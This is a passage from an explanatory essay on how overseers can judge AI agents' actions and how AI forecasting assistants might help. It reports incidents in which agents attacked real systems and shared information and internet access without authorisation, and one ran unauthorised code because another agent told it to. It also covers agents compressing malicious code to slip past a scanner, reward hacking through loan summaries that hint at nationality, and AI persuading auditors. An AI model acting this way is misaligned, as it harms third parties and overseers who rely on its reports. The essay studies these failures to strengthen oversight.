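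In Anthropic's incidents, the agents gained information during their runs, but nobody was reading it at the time. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it wasn't, partly because the system's clock gave the year as 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but didn't stop in any of them. A newer research model did stop when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

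OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and agents that rarely gave up. But there had been warnings about some of those events. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the agents' messages, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

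Both companies wrote their accounts knowing what had happened, so hindsight bias may make the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI says it is using hindsight when it concludes that some early signals should have led to a faster response. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, one would also need to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing. But the observations in late May and the alert in June don't depend on hindsight, because people at OpenAI noticed them at the time. Seeing a risk in agents that had found unauthorised ways to share information and reach the internet did not require predicting the date of a break-in.

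That risk would have been harder for an overseer judging one action at a time to see. The first message, on 12 May, only asked other agents for a missing file. Agents also reacted differently to the messages in July. Some refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

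OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They can follow that rule without predicting what the agents would do next.

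## Can AI assistance extend how far ahead an overseer can judge?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers when staff should stop agents, but not which actions to allow. Better predictions would help an overseer decide that, and a language model can improve them by finding facts the overseer lacks, drawing better conclusions from the facts the overseer has, or simulating what an action would do.

Each kind of help reduces a different part of the error. In the rename example, the reviewer who never searches the code and always gives a 1% chance of failure has an average penalty of 0.511 nats. An assistant that searches the code before each rename would cut this to 0.050, while one that only points out that about one rename in nine breaks the service would cut it to 0.344. Trying the change on a copy of the system would also cut it to 0.050, and might expose an old script that a search would miss. The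 last 0.050 comes from outages unrelated to the change, which the copy can't reveal because it doesn't share the original's power supply.

### People forecasting with an assistant

Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult a language model. One group's assistant was designed to give good forecasting advice, and another's was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. People with either assistant made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group's. Without one question with extreme results, the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. Since even deliberately poor advice helped, part of the benefit probably came from something other than the assistant's numbers, such as facts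 it mentioned or the extra thought it prompted.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared people who had access to one of four language models with people who had no model. The 77 people in the main analysis worked in teams of three, but each entered their own forecasts on ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Ming then grouped the people who had a model by how they used it.

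| Forecasters | Number | Brier score × 100 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The models alone, on average | 4 | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | | 3.5 |

The people who checked a guess with the model did worse than if they had always said 50%, which would have scored 25. According to Ming, they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. The 42 people with a model averaged about 13.6 overall, only slightly better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. Ming writes that the best group matched or beat the market, but its score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

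This was a pilot study, and two of its groups had only nine people. Ming also didn't assign participants a way of using the model, so the people in the best group, who scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, may have been better forecasters to begin with. Still, an overseer who forms an opinion of an action and then asks an assistant to check it is working much like the group that did worst.

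People and AI systems can also combine their forecasts by betting in the same market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports on markets where traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate. Overall, the mixed markets were at least as accurate as those with only people or only AI traders, though results varied between fields.

### AI forecasters against experts

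ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, about as much as the best models had improved in the previous year. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI at the top, along with several others whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

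The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that the institute says grows less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores are not updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

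Another problem is that human and AI forecasters on the market questions see the market's price from ten days before their forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. But 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

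The score of 51.5 probably understates what a well-equipped system could do without market prices, because *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that the baseline models had no access to news or market prices. But there are no prediction markets for questions like whether renaming a database field will break a billing script, so an overseer can't count on an assistant answering them as well as it answers ForecastBench questions.

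*AI forecasting in 2026* also reviews results from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although one of those margins could have been luck. They were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems are now close to expert level on questions about the next few months. The cup win doesn't prove that AI has overtaken the world's best forecasters, because the people who enter aren't necessarily the best.

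Much of AI forecasters' strength seems to come from finding information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. In a live test of the system described in *AIA Forecaster*, removing web search made the Brier score, where lower is better, 3.6 times as high, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Using past results to correct over- and underconfidence improved the Metaculus bots' Brier score by only 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

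Those figures come from different systems and questions, so they give only a rough idea of how much each kind of help improves forecasts. Some of the benefit of search may also come from finding other people's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model can match a crowd by looking up the crowd's answer.

### Longer lead times and "what if" questions

In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. An AI assistant that gave overseers a superforecaster's skill might therefore let them judge considerably further ahead, at least on geopolitical questions like those in the study.

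It is unclear whether AI forecasters keep their advantage at longer lead times. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously. Any advantage must disappear at the predictability horizon.

An overseer also has to answer a harder kind of question than those in most forecasting tournaments. They need to know how much more likely the payment service is to go down this week if they approve the change than if they reject it, not just whether it will go down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute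 thought that newer systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an overseer. Suppose an agent asks to restart a server mainly when the server is already failing. A forecaster will then be right to predict that outages often follow approved restarts, even though the restarts prevent more outages than they cause. An overseer who rejects restarts because of that forecast will cause more outages.

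The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how well AI systems predict causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from that point many times to see how the change affects the range of results. A software team can do the same on a test system, with and without the agent's change.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested a task close to an overseer's. Three language models proposed and made 288 changes to machine-learning programs. One change added a second model to a program and averaged the two models' predictions. Five language models then read the task, the current code and its score, the proposed idea and the new code, and predicted the new score.

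The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49. The weakest, Kimi K3, got 69% right and had an R² of 0.13. R² here measures how closely the predictions and results follow a straight line, so it ignores whether predictions are consistently too large or too small. Accuracy also varied by task, with Opus 5.5 having an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

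More reasoning helped the strongest models somewhat. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. The three strongest models were less accurate when they saw only the description of the idea without the new code, though most of the differences were within the margin of error.

An overseer should scale down the improvements that Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 predict, even though Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Any well-calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would appear to underestimate large changes by this test, because its forecasts vary less than the results do. An overseer has the prediction and wants to know the result. The same figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement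 of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averages about 0.8 (0.49 / 0.61). For Kimi K3, it averages about 0.6.

Much of the error that remained was probably forecaster error. When two models carried out the same idea, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other in 58 of 66 cases, and identical in 25. This suggests that the idea and the data largely determine the result, so a better forecaster could predict it more accurately. The evidence is limited because it covers only two models and three tasks, and many ideas hardly changed the score.

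Three of the five models were also predicting the results of their own ideas, and they were no more optimistic about those ideas than the other models were. This is encouraging for a team that wants an agent to forecast its own next steps, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that all the models share.

Language models can also predict the results of experiments on people. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) covers 3,068 predictions of effects from 39 papers and finds that AI was much more accurate than human forecasters, though the human forecasts were for different papers. A model may reproduce a published result from its training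 data rather than predict it. But that can't explain all of the accuracy, since *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 also did well on unpublished experiments.

Some researchers train models to simulate the participants in experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies that were not in its training data, the model's simulated answers matched the distribution of real answers 26% better than they did before the training.

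All these experiments on people measure averages or distributions over many participants, which are easier to predict than one person's choice. An assistant might therefore predict how customers in general will react to an outage, but be much worse at predicting whether one of them will write a post that spreads widely.

### Where to expect large gains

AI assistance should help most where someone could have known the answer but the overseer didn't. An assistant can search an entire codebase, read every log and run the checks that a tired reviewer skips. Most of the silent faults that people missed when working with a coding agent were of this kind, as were some of the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. An assistant with access to OpenAI's internal reports might have alerted the staff on call in June to what another team had seen in May.

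The gains will be much smaller where tiny differences decide the result, because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors in a forecast of server load double every hour, an assistant that makes the initial error ten times smaller extends the forecast by only about three hours. Better reasoning about the same measurements adds nothing if the overseer already uses them perfectly.

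Usually nobody knows in advance whether an overseer is limited by unforeseeable consequences or by forecaster error. The Hindustan Times suggests that continued progress in AI forecasting may show how much of the future is unknowable and how much is merely unknown so far. But a lack of progress, in AI forecasting or any other kind, wouldn't show which limit applies.

### Trusting the predictor

With an assistant, an overseer can approve actions they don't fully understand, but they have to trust the assistant about those actions. A fact the overseer can check requires little trust. If the assistant says line 40 of a billing script uses the old field name, the overseer can look at that line. A bare prediction that a change will save 50 hours is much harder to check.

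Farquhar and colleagues use their loan task to show how even an accurate predictor can fail an overseer. Suppose the overseer opens a prediction market on how well each summary of an application will score, and uses the price as the approval. Traders may notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality, which the agent is supposed to ignore. They will correctly expect a higher score and push up the price, but they have no incentive to explain why.

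Traders who notice the hint should price the summary near 1 point, while traders who miss it should price it near 0.4, the most an agent can average without using nationality. So the better the traders are at forecasting, the more the overseer rewards the hack. The traders predicted the score correctly, so this isn't forecaster error. The overseer asked them about the score instead of asking whether the agent was making fair decisions, which is what mattered.

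Simulation has the same weakness, which is why the hints at nationality returned when a copy of the model finished the loan task.

An assistant may also persuade an overseer of something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people changed others' views in text conversations. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In another study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

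The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much information it could produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI system limited to human speed and reply length did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong aims could use such persuasive skill on the people who audit it, but their experiments didn't test this. The participants were members of the public discussing politics, where there is often no simple way to check who is right, whereas an overseer can run the code. People who already knew more about a topic were also less affected. Among them, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

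Suppose an overseer and an AI assistant each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 20% still do. Errors that the assistant shares with the agent are also harder to notice, and an assistant built on the same model as the agent may accept its mistaken reasoning. A second copy of Claude Mythos 5, for instance, might have agreed with the first that its target, which was real, was only a simulation.

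Training can make this worse by favouring the actions that the assistant misjudges. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. If developers train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and penalise what the scanner finds, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent would not learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the plan look better in advance. But if approval depends on the scanner, hiding the code raises approval, and the agent can hide it in a single step.

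### Possible remedies

Using a different model for the assistant than for the agent could reduce shared errors. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that when three different leading models reviewed one another's forecasts, the forecasts became significantly more accurate, while copies of the same model gained nothing from doing so. This is good evidence for using different models on ordinary forecasting questions, but none of those models was trying to get a bad forecast past the others, as an agent trained against an assistant might. Models from different companies may also have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

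Critique and debate are more direct ways to help a person judge a long task. In critique, one model looks for faults in another's work, while in debate, two models argue for and against the work and the person decides. The deliberation result suggests that different models can correct each other's forecasts, but it doesn't show that a person would judge an agent's work better after reading the exchange. A person who can't follow the technical details may side with the more persuasive model. A critic that points to a line of code or a failed test gives the overseer something to check.

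Letting the agent explain its own action can also help, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, since the agent can earn approval with a misleading explanation. Limiting the length of explanations might reduce that risk. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support this for political persuasion, but a short explanation of a complicated change may leave out a fact the overseer needs.

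An assistant could also withhold answers and ask questions that prompt the overseer to reason. Ming tried this with 30 more people, and the share who reasoned back and forth with the assistant rose from 21% to 30%. But people who would otherwise have copied the model's answer scored 14.9, no better than people without a model, and users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

None of these remedies fixes the prediction market, because its forecast was already accurate. The overseer has to ask it a different question, such as whether the loan decision would change if only the applicant's nationality changed. Farquhar and colleagues used this test to detect the hack in their own agents, although they didn't try it with a real market. The test worked because they already suspected nationality. To find out whether a predictor would report a hack the overseer hadn't thought of, a team could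 hide known hacks among an agent's proposals and count how many the predictor reports without being asked about them.
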